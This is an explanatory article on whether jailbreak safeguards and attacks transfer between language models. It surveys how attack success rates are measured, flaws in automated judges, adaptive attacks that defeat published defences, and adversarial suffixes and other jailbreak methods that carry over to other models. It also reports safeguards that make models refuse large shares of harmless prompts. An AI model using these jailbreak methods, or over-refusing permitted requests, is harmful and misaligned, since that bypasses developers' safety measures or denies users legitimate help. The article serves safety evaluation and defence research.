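# Do Safeguard Results Transfer Between Language Models?

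## What a safeguard result is, and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The companies that build these models try to stop them from producing certain kinds of text, such as working malware, weapons instructions and encouragement to self-harm. A safeguard is any measure with that purpose, such as an instruction to the model, a filter, extra training or monitoring. Researchers test a safeguard by attacking a model with and without it and counting how often the attacks work. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) write in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that designers validate most safeguards on a single model, and that nobody had systematically studied whether the benefit carries over to others.

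That leaves a practical problem for deployers, the organisations that use a model in a product. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot for patients, and its engineers read that a safeguard cut successful attacks by 40 percentage points on a different model from theirs. The engineers cannot tell from this number whether to expect 40 points, a smaller benefit, or none on their own model, partly because "the safeguard transfers" can mean at least four different things.

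### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model first goes through pretraining on a very large body of text, which enables it to continue nearly any kind of text, including harmful text. The developer, the company that builds the model, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim of this second stage as behaviour in line with a written statement of values, which the company calls a constitution. In this stage the model learns to refuse requests for help with something harmful. OpenAI credits its model GPT-6 Astra with "safely completing unsafe requests" as well as with fewer needless refusals, so a good response to a risky question may be partial help rather than a flat refusal.

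Whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some weaknesses in how its newest model handled conversations about suicide, self-harm and child safety, and said that updates to the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai, had largely dealt with them. Because those updates changed the instructions rather than the model, a company that builds on the same model and writes its own instructions would not get them automatically.

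The model may also have filters around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block the response when a request or an output looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of usage for signs of abuse. It also reports that the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same model and face different safeguards.

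A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is, and the model declines. The user then asks for a ten-question quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key, and the model names the murderer in the key. The second request is a jailbreak because it gets the model to reveal the same information in a different format.

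*SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and safeguards (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines the term similarly. The attacker transforms a request that the model would normally refuse, and the attack succeeds if a judge (a rule, a model or a person) finds that the response fulfils the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request because the disguise may have made the wording unrecognisable. In the example, the judge checks whether the reply names the murderer, regardless of the quality of the quiz.

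Filters give the attacker a second obstacle. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey limited to safeguards that monitor a model but are not part of its training, counts an attack as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. A filter that searched replies for the murderer's name would block the quiz, even though the model had written it.

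### Where safeguards act

Xu and colleagues sort safeguards into five groups according to where they intervene. In the table below, "weights" means the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

| Place | What the safeguard does | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Screens or alters the user's text | A guard model: a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe | The text |
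| In the instructions | Adds safety rules to the system prompt | A standing reminder to answer responsibly | Control of the system prompt |
| In the weights | Changes the model by further training | Training on well-handled harmful requests | The weights |
| During generation | Reads or steers the model's internal state as it writes | A probe that flags suspicious internal activity | The model's internals |
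| After the model | Checks the finished reply, then blocks or revises it | A guard model that reads request and reply together | The text |

The boundaries between stages are not always clear. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, use six stages because they separate blocking an input from rewriting it, and blocking an output from revising it. They count safety system prompts as rewriting the input. Circuit breaking, which stops the model when its internal state turns towards harmful content, is also classified in different ways. Xu and colleagues list it as training, while Wang and colleagues list it as a safeguard that works during generation. Both classifications are reasonable, since the developer installs it by training and it takes effect as the model writes.

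Real products often combine safeguards in more than one of these places. To prevent misuse of Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, Anthropic runs a probe on the model's internal activity across all traffic and passes whatever the probe flags to a separate classifier. On most interfaces, when this system flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A test of "Fable 5.1" on cybersecurity requests is therefore a test of a system of several models.

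Sorting safeguards by where they act shows which ones a deployer can move to another model. A safeguard that works only on text can be added to almost any model, whereas protection in the weights has to be trained again for each one. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) calls safeguards that act on prompts "model-agnostic" and counts this as a practical advantage. Xu and colleagues go further and also call some safeguards transferable. One column of their comparison table marks whether each safeguard is "model-agnostic and transferable across LLMs", with a tick for every filter and for the one system-prompt method, and a cross for every method that trains the target model.

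But that column doesn't distinguish whether a safeguard can be moved to another model from whether it works there. A reminder in the system prompt is as portable as a safeguard can be, since it can be copied and pasted. Whether it reduces the number of successful attacks on the second model depends on how that model was trained to respond to such reminders, and can only be determined by experiment. The same survey proposes three measures of how well *attacks* transfer between models, but its measures for safeguards cover only effectiveness, computing overhead and effect on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about portability, and think many existing safeguards do not adapt readily to other models, attacks or settings.

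### What the success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having produced harmful output. Suppose a tester disguises 100 harmful requests and sends each to a model once. The judge counts 60 of the replies as harmful, so the ASR is 60%. With a safeguard in place, the judge counts only 20 as harmful, so the ASR falls to 20%.

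Helm and colleagues would report that improvement as a drop of 40 points. Xu and colleagues would divide the drop by the starting rate, 40/60, and report that the safeguard stopped two thirds of the attacks that used to work. Both descriptions are correct, but they can lead to different comparisons between models. If the same safeguard takes a second model from 30% to 10%, it has again stopped two thirds of the successful attacks, but the drop is only 20 points.

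Luo and Han also divide by the starting rate, and then average over several attacks. The average can hide large differences between attacks. With two attacks, a safeguard that stops one completely and has no effect on the other scores 50%, the same as a safeguard that halves the success rate of both. But the first safeguard would not stop an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

The ASR also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or requests. Say the tester tries each of the 100 requests five times, and 100 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 60 different requests. The ASR is 20% if the tester counts attempts, but 60% if the tester counts requests that succeeded at least once. Luo and Han give formulas for both, and for a version that counts a request as broken if any of several variants of an attack works on it.

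ASR also doesn't measure how much a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness. A model that never gives a substantive answer has an ASR of zero but is useless. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it concedes that users find this frustrating.

A safeguard result describes how one safeguard performed on one model in one configuration, against one set of attacks, with one judge and one way of counting. Moving to another model often changes some of the other conditions too.

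### Four meanings of transfer

Call the model on which researchers developed or tested a safeguard the source model, and the model to which someone then applies it the target model. (The same words serve for attacks: an attack transfers if an attacker develops it on the source model and it also works on the target.) Someone who says that a safeguard result transfers might be making any of these claims:

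- **Same direction.** The safeguard lowers the ASR on both models.
- **Same size.** It lowers the ASR by the same amount on both, in points or as a share of the starting rate.
- **Same order of safeguards.** If one safeguard leaves a lower ASR than another on the source model, it does so on the target model as well.
- **Same order of models.** If one model has a lower ASR than another under one safeguard, it also has the lower ASR under a different safeguard.

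The first of these is enough for the opening example to count as a success in the ordinary sense of "it works there too". The other three are stronger, and all of them can fail while the first holds. The invented figures in the following table show how. Each cell gives the ASR without a safeguard and then with it.

| Invented figures | Safeguard X | Safeguard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% → 20% | 60% → 35% |
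| Model B | 50% → 40% | 50% → 15% |

Both safeguards lower the ASR on both models, so the direction of the effect is the same throughout, but its size varies. Safeguard X lowers the ASR by 40 points on Model A and 10 on Model B, which means it stops two thirds of the successful attacks on Model A and one fifth on Model B. The order of the safeguards also changes, since X is the better choice on Model A and Y on Model B. The order of the models depends on the safeguard too, with Model A safer under X and Model B safer under Y.

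The four claims are not fully independent. If each safeguard lowered ASR by the same number of points on every model, the safeguards would rank the same on every model, and the models would rank the same under every safeguard. The same holds if each safeguard removes a fixed share of every model's ASR. But both rankings can stay the same even when the reductions differ between models, and one ranking can stay the same while the other changes. For example, if Model B's ASR were instead 10% under X and 40% under Y, X would be the better safeguard on both models, but Model B would be the safer model under X and the less safe one under Y.

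Which claim matters depends on the decision. The hospital has already chosen its model, so if its engineers are choosing between X and Y, they need the order of safeguards to carry over. If they run Model B but rely on results from Model A, they will install X and leave 40% of attacks succeeding, where Y would have left 15%. If they are only deciding whether to install X, they need the direction of the effect to carry over, and enough of its size to justify the harmless requests X will block. A company using a published robustness ranking to choose a model needs the order of models to stay the same when the safeguard changes. An engineer who must keep the ASR below some ceiling needs the actual rate on the hospital's own model. Even if the ASR falls by exactly the same amount on both models, the engineer can't calculate that rate until someone has measured the starting rate on the hospital's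 model.

Helm and colleagues give the most explicit definition of safeguard transfer. They take the safeguard that gives the source model its lowest ASR, apply it to the target model, and record how many points the target's ASR falls. In the invented table, applying Model A's best safeguard to Model B lowers Model B's ASR by 10 points. This is a fair measure of that safeguard's effect, but it doesn't show that the other safeguard would have lowered Model B's ASR by 35 points.

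### Why retesting everything is hard

Transfer matters because deployers cannot keep the same model for years or cheaply repeat every test. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a community-run tracker of software releases. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed 16 active models. Anthropic had told customers on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became unavailable on 30 November. A deployer who had tuned a safeguard to it had two months to move to a successor.

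OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare "outputs, latency, and cost". This is sensible advice for an ordinary product, but a customer could follow it fully without sending the new model an attack.

Safeguard research also lags behind new models. For their main comparison of safeguards, published in September 2026, Luo and Han used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two models from 2023, partly because both were cheap to run and easy to attack. They then checked their recommendations on two newer models.

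Each model also runs in many configurations. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. OpenAI lets developers change GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort, roughly how much it works through a problem before answering, during a conversation. Helm and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, a model needs a new evaluation after further training or any change to its system prompt or the other material in its context. Giving each of their 2,622 test prompts once to the 82 models in their study requires about 215,000 responses, and testing each additional safeguard the same way requires as many again.

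## Why success rates from different models are hard to compare

Deployers who cannot retest every model have to rely on published attack success rates (ASRs), but a higher ASR does not necessarily mean weaker safeguards, because the rate depends partly on who or what judges the replies. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave the same 250 attack prompts to seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. According to one judge, the ASR was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. According to a second judge, the same replies gave ASRs of 17.2% and 18.4%.

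### An error over apostrophes

The first judge was a simple rule that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. The phrases on the list had straight apostrophes, but Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones, so a reply that began with a curly "I can’t" could be counted as a successful attack. At least 49 of the 102 successes recorded against the model were refusals of this kind. Counting them as refusals lowers its ASR from 40.8% to 21.2%, which is most of the way to the second judge's figure.

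The rule also usually counted a success when a model failed to decode a request disguised in a code and wrote something confused. It missed replies that included a refusal phrase but then helped anyway, which may partly explain why Mistral-7B's ASR on undisguised requests was 16% under the rule and 46% under the second judge. The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models under the rule but the second least vulnerable under the second judge, which ranked Mistral-7B as the most vulnerable, with an ASR of 62%.

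The second judge was a content judge, a language model that reads each reply and decides whether it contains harmful material. Niloy and Rahaman used Phi-4-14B, which was also one of the seven models under test, so it graded its own replies too. It sorted replies into harmful, partly harmful, refusal and confused, and the researchers counted the first two as successes. They chose that rule after seeing the results and warn that they have not yet validated the judge against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert labeller found much less harm than the judge did. If only the fully harmful replies count, the ASR across all seven models drops from 29.1% to 2.6%, and the two Llama models have four successes and one success out of 250. The apostrophe error is good evidence that the original 24-point gap was mostly false, but it does not establish that the true rates are 17% and 18%.

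Even with a perfect judge, an overall attack success rate (ASR) would depend on the mix of attacks. Niloy and Rahaman used 50 prompts from each of five attack families, and the ASR, as measured by the content judge, ranged from 7.7% for direct requests to 62.3% for disguised text. With a hypothetical framing, the ASR was 82% for Llama-3.2-3B and 32% for Phi-4-14B. With disguised text, it was 60% and 62%, so a tester who used only disguised text would conclude that the two models were about equally safe. The study found no significant link between model size and ASR, but with seven models and this judge, that is weak evidence either way.

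### Judges make different mistakes on different models

Phrase matching greatly overstates attack success when a model neither refuses nor helps. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small models. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language had an average ASR of 96.0% by phrase matching, the highest of the eight, and 2.7% by a content judge, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to these attacks, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching is still popular because it is free and instant. Helm and colleagues use it as the main measure for their 82 models, alongside a language-model judge.

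Content judges are not reliably accurate either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with human labels. The sample had equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. One judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The sample was hard because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The result is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on obvious refusals, which are easy to recognise, but flagged replies are the ones counted in an ASR. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two newer judges still give ASRs that differ by about 30% for the same models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

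Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors can create a difference between models. In their example, two models each give harmful replies to exactly half of all attacks, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. Out of 100 replies from the first model, the judge correctly flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 harmless ones, for an ASR of 46%. For the second model, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, for an ASR of 60%. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, but the measured ASRs differ by 14 points even though the models are equally safe. A tester who knows only the judge's overall accuracy cannot correct for this.

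The choice of prompts may also distort success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published test that reported an ASR of over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten prompts about political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Answering an acceptable question raises a model's ASR even though the model has done nothing wrong.

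### Twelve successes against ten

Niloy and Rahaman then tried four safeguards on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 of their prompts (10 disguised text and 10 role-play). They scored the replies with the phrase-matching judge and call the results provisional because the judge is flawed. The table gives the ASR with each safeguard in place.

| Safeguard | Mistral-7B (50% without) | Llama-3.1-8B (45% without) | Harmless prompts blocked |
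|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list that blocks suspicious wording | 35% | 25% | 0 of 10 |
| Self-reminder: a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them | 10% | 5% | Not measured |
| Paraphrasing: the model rewrites the user's text before answering it | 60% | 5% | 0 of 10 |
| Filter that blocks unusual-looking text | 50% | 45% | 0 of 10 |

Paraphrasing nearly eliminates successful attacks on one model, but on Mistral-7B they increase from 10 to 12. That increase could easily be due to chance, even though the contrast seems to be the clearest case of a safeguard failing to transfer. If paraphrasing had no effect on Mistral-7B and the 22 successes were split at random between the two runs, a gap of two or more would still appear about 75% of the time.

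Pairing the results by prompt would not help here, although both runs used the same 20 prompts and a paired comparison can sometimes detect a smaller change. Even if only two prompts changed outcome, both for the worse, two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change is from a 19-point fall to a 37-point rise, using Newcombe's method, which is suited to small samples. A tester would need about 390 prompts in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 60%.

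(The choice of method matters at this size. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of model evaluations, argues against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For one success in 20, the usual formula gives a range from about −5% to 15%, and an ASR cannot be negative.)

The fall on Llama-3.1-8B, from nine successes to one, is much harder to attribute to chance. A gap that large would arise at random less than 1% of the time, and the interval for the reduction runs from 13 to 61 points. The experiment also supports, though only barely, the claim that paraphrasing lowered the measured ASR more on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral-7B, with an interval for the difference of 10 to 84 points. It does not support the claim that paraphrasing made Mistral-7B less safe. Niloy and Rahaman do not make that claim, and call the increase a "directional signal".

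The judge may also have affected the result. The rule often miscounted Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, and half of the prompts were of the kind that produced confused replies. If paraphrasing led the model to give a plain refusal that the rule could recognise, the ASR would fall even though the model had become no less harmful. The researchers did not rescore these runs with the content judge, so the size of this effect is unknown.

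*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that tested 11 safeguards on six models, suggests the opposite for Llama. Paraphrasing raised the share of unsafe requests that Llama-3.1-8B accepted from 7.5% to 31.5%, but raised Mistral-7B's share only from 28% to 31%. The requests were undisguised, so paraphrasing had no disguise to remove, and the study used a different judge. Both results could be right, because whether paraphrasing protects Llama-3.1-8B depends on the attack.

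### Different starting points

The models in Zhang and colleagues' study also accepted very different percentages of unsafe requests without a safeguard, from 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 31.5% for Phi-3.5. With such different starting rates, a safeguard can seem to help one model more in percentage points and another more relative to its starting rate. For example, having the model analyse the user's intention before it answers cut the acceptance rate from 28% to 14% for Mistral-7B and from 7.5% to 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B had the larger drop in percentage points (14 against 5.5), but Llama-3.1-8B had the larger drop relative to its starting rate (73% against 50%).

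Llama-3.1-8B could not have improved by 14 points, because its attack success rate started at only 7.5%. Ranking safeguards by points therefore favours those tested on models that were easy to attack. Looking only at the final rate creates the opposite bias, because any safeguard looks better on a model that already resists attacks. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* that safeguards should be judged by their gain over the model's own training, and that reporting only the rate with the safeguard in place can mislead. This matters more as models improve, since an old safeguard may show an excellent final rate on a new model while contributing almost nothing.

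### One attempt or many

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of success. The researchers sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. By the content judge's count, none succeeded on a single attempt, but half succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. From an informal reading of the replies, the researchers put the share that succeeded within 100 attempts at 42%.

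Published comparisons do not always give each attack the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found one that reported an attack success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 samples per request in which to succeed, while the older attack had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per sample has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 samples.

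Every model needs the same number of attempts, but the result still depends on what that number is. Suppose Model A always complies with 10 particular requests out of 100 and never with the rest, while Model B has a 10% chance of complying with any of the 100 on each attempt. With one attempt per request, both have an expected ASR of 10%. With 20 attempts per request, counting a request as successful if any attempt works, Model A's ASR is still 10%, while Model B's expected ASR is about 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar in Llama 2. As they made its word choice more random, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose.

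A tester can also count a request as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. If an attack works half the time, its ASR over five attempts is 97% when one success is enough and 3% when all five must succeed. The first count fits the usual worry, which is an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

### What a low rate costs

The self-reminder did best in Niloy and Rahaman's test, cutting the ASR by 40 points on both models. They did not measure how often it made the models refuse harmless requests, so the drop could reflect a good safeguard or a model that now refuses far too much. Their figures for the other three safeguards are only somewhat reassuring, because a filter that blocked a quarter of all harmless requests would still let ten out of ten through about one time in 18.

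The choice of harmless prompts matters as well as the number. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a self-reminder on a diffusion language model, a type that refines many words at once instead of writing them in order. The model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions on science, mathematics and coding. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the self-reminder raised the refusal rate from 12% to 20%. A hospital chatbot would get many questions like those in XSTest, such as questions about overdoses.

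Models with almost the same ASR can differ greatly in how many safe prompts they refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested a safeguard that makes the model examine each request before answering. It cut the share of unsafe requests accepted to 1% on Mistral-7B and 1.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, so by ASR alone it transferred very well. But the share of safe XSTest prompts refused outright rose from 0.4% to 80.8% on Mistral-7B, and from 4.8% to 17.2% on Llama-3.1-8B.

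A safeguard's side effects can even go in opposite directions on different models. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a safeguard called SAGE with an irrelevant image attached to each prompt. On Google's Gemini models, it brought the ASR close to zero, but the models refused between 76% and 100% of harmless prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it left an ASR of 5% and reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 62% to 22%. Comparing ASRs alone would favor the Gemini results despite their much higher rate of refusing harmless prompts.

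### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Niloy and Rahaman reused prompts that they had not adjusted to any of the four safeguards. Using a fixed list of attacks takes little effort and gives every model the same test, but a real attacker will try to get around a safeguard, as the tester does in an adaptive attack.

A safeguard's attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on whether the attacks were tailored to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published safeguards. Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attackers had considerable computing resources, so these figures apply to determined opponents rather than casual users. Still, a safeguard with a near-zero ASR on a fixed list of attacks may do almost nothing to stop the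 people its developer worries about most.

Adaptive attacks raise the ASR more for some safeguards than for others, which can change which safeguard looks better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers a related threat, in which a web page carries hidden instructions for an AI system that browses on a user's behalf. Against fixed attacks on one such system, a safeguard called SnapGuard failed 15.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for another called DeAction. Against adaptive attacks, SnapGuard did worse than DeAction, failing 80.6% of the time compared with 74.1%.

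*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an output filter prevented every leak in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every safeguard that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed. The strongest of those that failed lasted between 247 and 277 rounds, so a tester who stopped at 200 rounds would have seen no difference between them and the filter. The harm tested was disclosure of protected information, which is probably easier for a filter to recognise than harmful advice in general.

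### When to believe a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The two numbers must be estimates of quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be an accurate estimate. For a claim that a safeguard works better on one model than on another, that comes to something like the following:

- The tester uses the same prompts, number of attempts and definition of success on both models, and has checked that answering the prompts would actually be harmful.
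- People have checked the judge's decisions separately for each model, with and without the safeguard. The second part is easy to forget. Circuit breaking, for instance, can make a model write nonsense in place of a harmful answer, and a judge may misread it.
- Each model has its own baseline without the safeguard, and the tester reports the change both in points and as a share of that baseline.
- There are enough prompts for a confidence interval on the *difference between the two effects* to exclude zero.
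- The tester measures refusals of harmless prompts on both models, including prompts that merely sound dangerous.
- Each model with its safeguard faces adaptive attacks, with similar effort spent on each.

A mediocre judge can still show whether a safeguard lowers the ASR at all. Suppose that a judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, and that the safeguard does not change those error rates. A true fall of 40 percentage points will then show up as a fall of 24. The size is wrong but the direction is right, so the judge can support only the weakest claim of transfer.

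## Experiments on whether attacks carry over between models, and why

Researchers have been trying attacks from one language model on others since at least 2023. If the same attack works on two models, the models presumably share a weakness, and the experiments support this, at least for some attacks and some pairs of models. Concluding that the same safeguard would fix both models requires a further assumption.

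### Suffixes developed on open models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find jailbreaks automatically. A program searches for a suffix, a short, usually meaningless string of text to put after a harmful request. It keeps changes to the suffix that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search uses the model's weights, so an attacker can run it only on a model whose weights are available.

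The researchers ran the search on open-weight models, mainly two sizes of Vicuna, and looked for a single suffix that would work for many requests and on several models. Their method got harmful output from Vicuna for 99 of 100 requests. They then tried their suffixes on commercial models whose weights they could not see. The success rate was as high as 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2, and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude.

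Keeping a model's weights secret therefore did not protect it from attacks that rely on weights, because an attacker could use another model's weights instead. But transfer was very uneven from the start. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models might have been the most vulnerable because Vicuna, which the attacks were developed on, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would have made it a partial copy of the target.

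Later work with the same search method found more limited transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open-weight models. Suffixes from Qwen-2.5-3B rarely worked on Llama-3.2-1B, but transfer in the other direction was much more common. Many suffixes did not even carry over to a different request on the same model. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, only 552 of 40,000 request-suffix combinations (1.4%) succeeded.

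These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Ball and colleagues optimised each suffix for one request on one model, while Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked across many requests and several models. A typical suffix does not transfer widely, but a determined attacker can find one that does.

### Thirteen attacks on new targets

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues compared transfer for a wider range of attacks as part of their evaluation framework, Security Cube. They used 13 attacks to build prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B). They then gave the prompts to three target models (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B).

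Their transfer ratio is *γ* = *η*/*α*, where *α* is an attack's ASR on the source model and *η* is the ASR of its prompts on the target model. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time on the source and 30% on the target has a ratio of 0.5.

| Attack | General approach | Average success on targets | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Tunes the wording using the model's output probabilities | 43.4% | 0.46 |
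| PAP | Persuasive framing | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an innocent-looking task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Builds up over several turns | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Another language model writes the prompts | 30.0% | 0.65 |
| PAIR | Another language model revises the prompt in response to feedback | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Flip | Fixed rearrangement of the text | 22.9% | 1.32 |
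| Multijail | Translation into other languages | 19.2% | 0.95 |
| CodeAttacker | Presents the request as code | 18.0% | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | Human-designed strategy, partly automated | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on ready-made templates | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| BON | Many small random edits | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Encodes the request | 3.7% | 0.14 |

Average success on the targets ranges from 3.7% to 43.4%, so even the attack that transferred best failed more than half the time on average. The ratio alone is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Multijail has an average ratio of 0.95 but succeeded only 19% of the time on the targets, while LLM-Adaptive has less than half that ratio but succeeded more than twice as often.

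PAIR, Flip and DrAttack have average ratios above 1, so they seem to work better on the target than on the source model, where the attacker built the prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is more capable or more cautious than the target. A prompt revised many times against a strict model may still fail on that model but easily get past a laxer one.

That explanation makes sense for PAIR, which uses the source model's replies to revise its prompts. It fits Flip less well, because Flip applies fixed formatting and would produce the same prompts whatever the source model was. For a static attack like Flip, "transfer success" is the target's ASR, and the ratio only compares how vulnerable the two models are.

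The averaging probably inflates these ratios as well. In the study's main comparison, DrAttack had an average ASR of 26% on the four source models and 11.4% on the targets. The corresponding averages were 39% and 28% for PAIR, and 44% and 23% for Flip. If the source rates in the transfer test were similar, all three attacks did worse overall on the targets than on the sources, despite their ratios.

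This can happen because a very low success rate on the source model produces a very high ratio. DrAttack's ASR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 2.5%. If the prompts built on that model worked 20% of the time on some target, the ratio for that pair would be 8. Averaged with three other pairs that each have a ratio of 0.5, the result is about 2.4, even though the attack was half as successful on the target in three of the four pairs.

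Still, attacks may plausibly transfer more easily from strict models to lax ones. This is consistent with the finding that suffixes developed on Llama worked on Qwen, while those developed on Qwen rarely worked on Llama. A search on a lax model can stop as soon as it finds a prompt that is barely good enough, and a stricter model will probably refuse that prompt. Xu and colleagues conclude that weaker models face more risk once attackers can use stronger ones to develop their prompts.

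An attack that does nothing can also seem to transfer if the target model rarely refuses requests. If the target would have answered the plain request anyway, the disguised version still counts as a success, and the transfer ratio does not correct for this. When Ball and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen, they avoided the problem by leaving out requests that the target answered without a suffix.

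An attacker with access to the new model can also rerun the attack from scratch instead of reusing a finished prompt. To measure how widely a method works when rerun, Xu and colleagues take each model's share of the attack's total success, square the shares and add them up. The result is 0.10 if all ten models are equally vulnerable and 1 if all the successes are on one model. CodeAttacker scores 0.11, close to the minimum. LLM-Adaptive, the attack that transferred best on average, scores 0.16 because it succeeds more than 90% of the time on six of the ten models and at most 5% of the time on the other four.

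### Models that organise harmless text in the same way

These averages don't help predict whether a particular prompt will transfer between a particular pair of models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for general predictors of transfer. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models, or about two million replies in total. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters.

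A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how harmful and helpful it was. The researchers defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies, and its success as the highest of the ten scores. The distinction matters because, for nearly one prompt in five, the same model gave both a reply that scored 0 and a reply that scored 1.

They then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect prediction. A high score means that the same prompts tend to work on both models. The score doesn't measure how many prompts work, so two very robust models could also score highly.

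The other predictor is how similar the two models are internally. A model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar lists are "near" each other. The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded these numbers about four fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt. In most models, the nearest neighbours of a request for a bread recipe would presumably be other requests about cooking.

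The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs they have in common, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two models share 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their two lists for a prompt contain 140 different neighbours, and the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. The measure depends only on which prompts are near each other, so it can compare models that store information in different ways. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure separate from whatever makes the models refuse.

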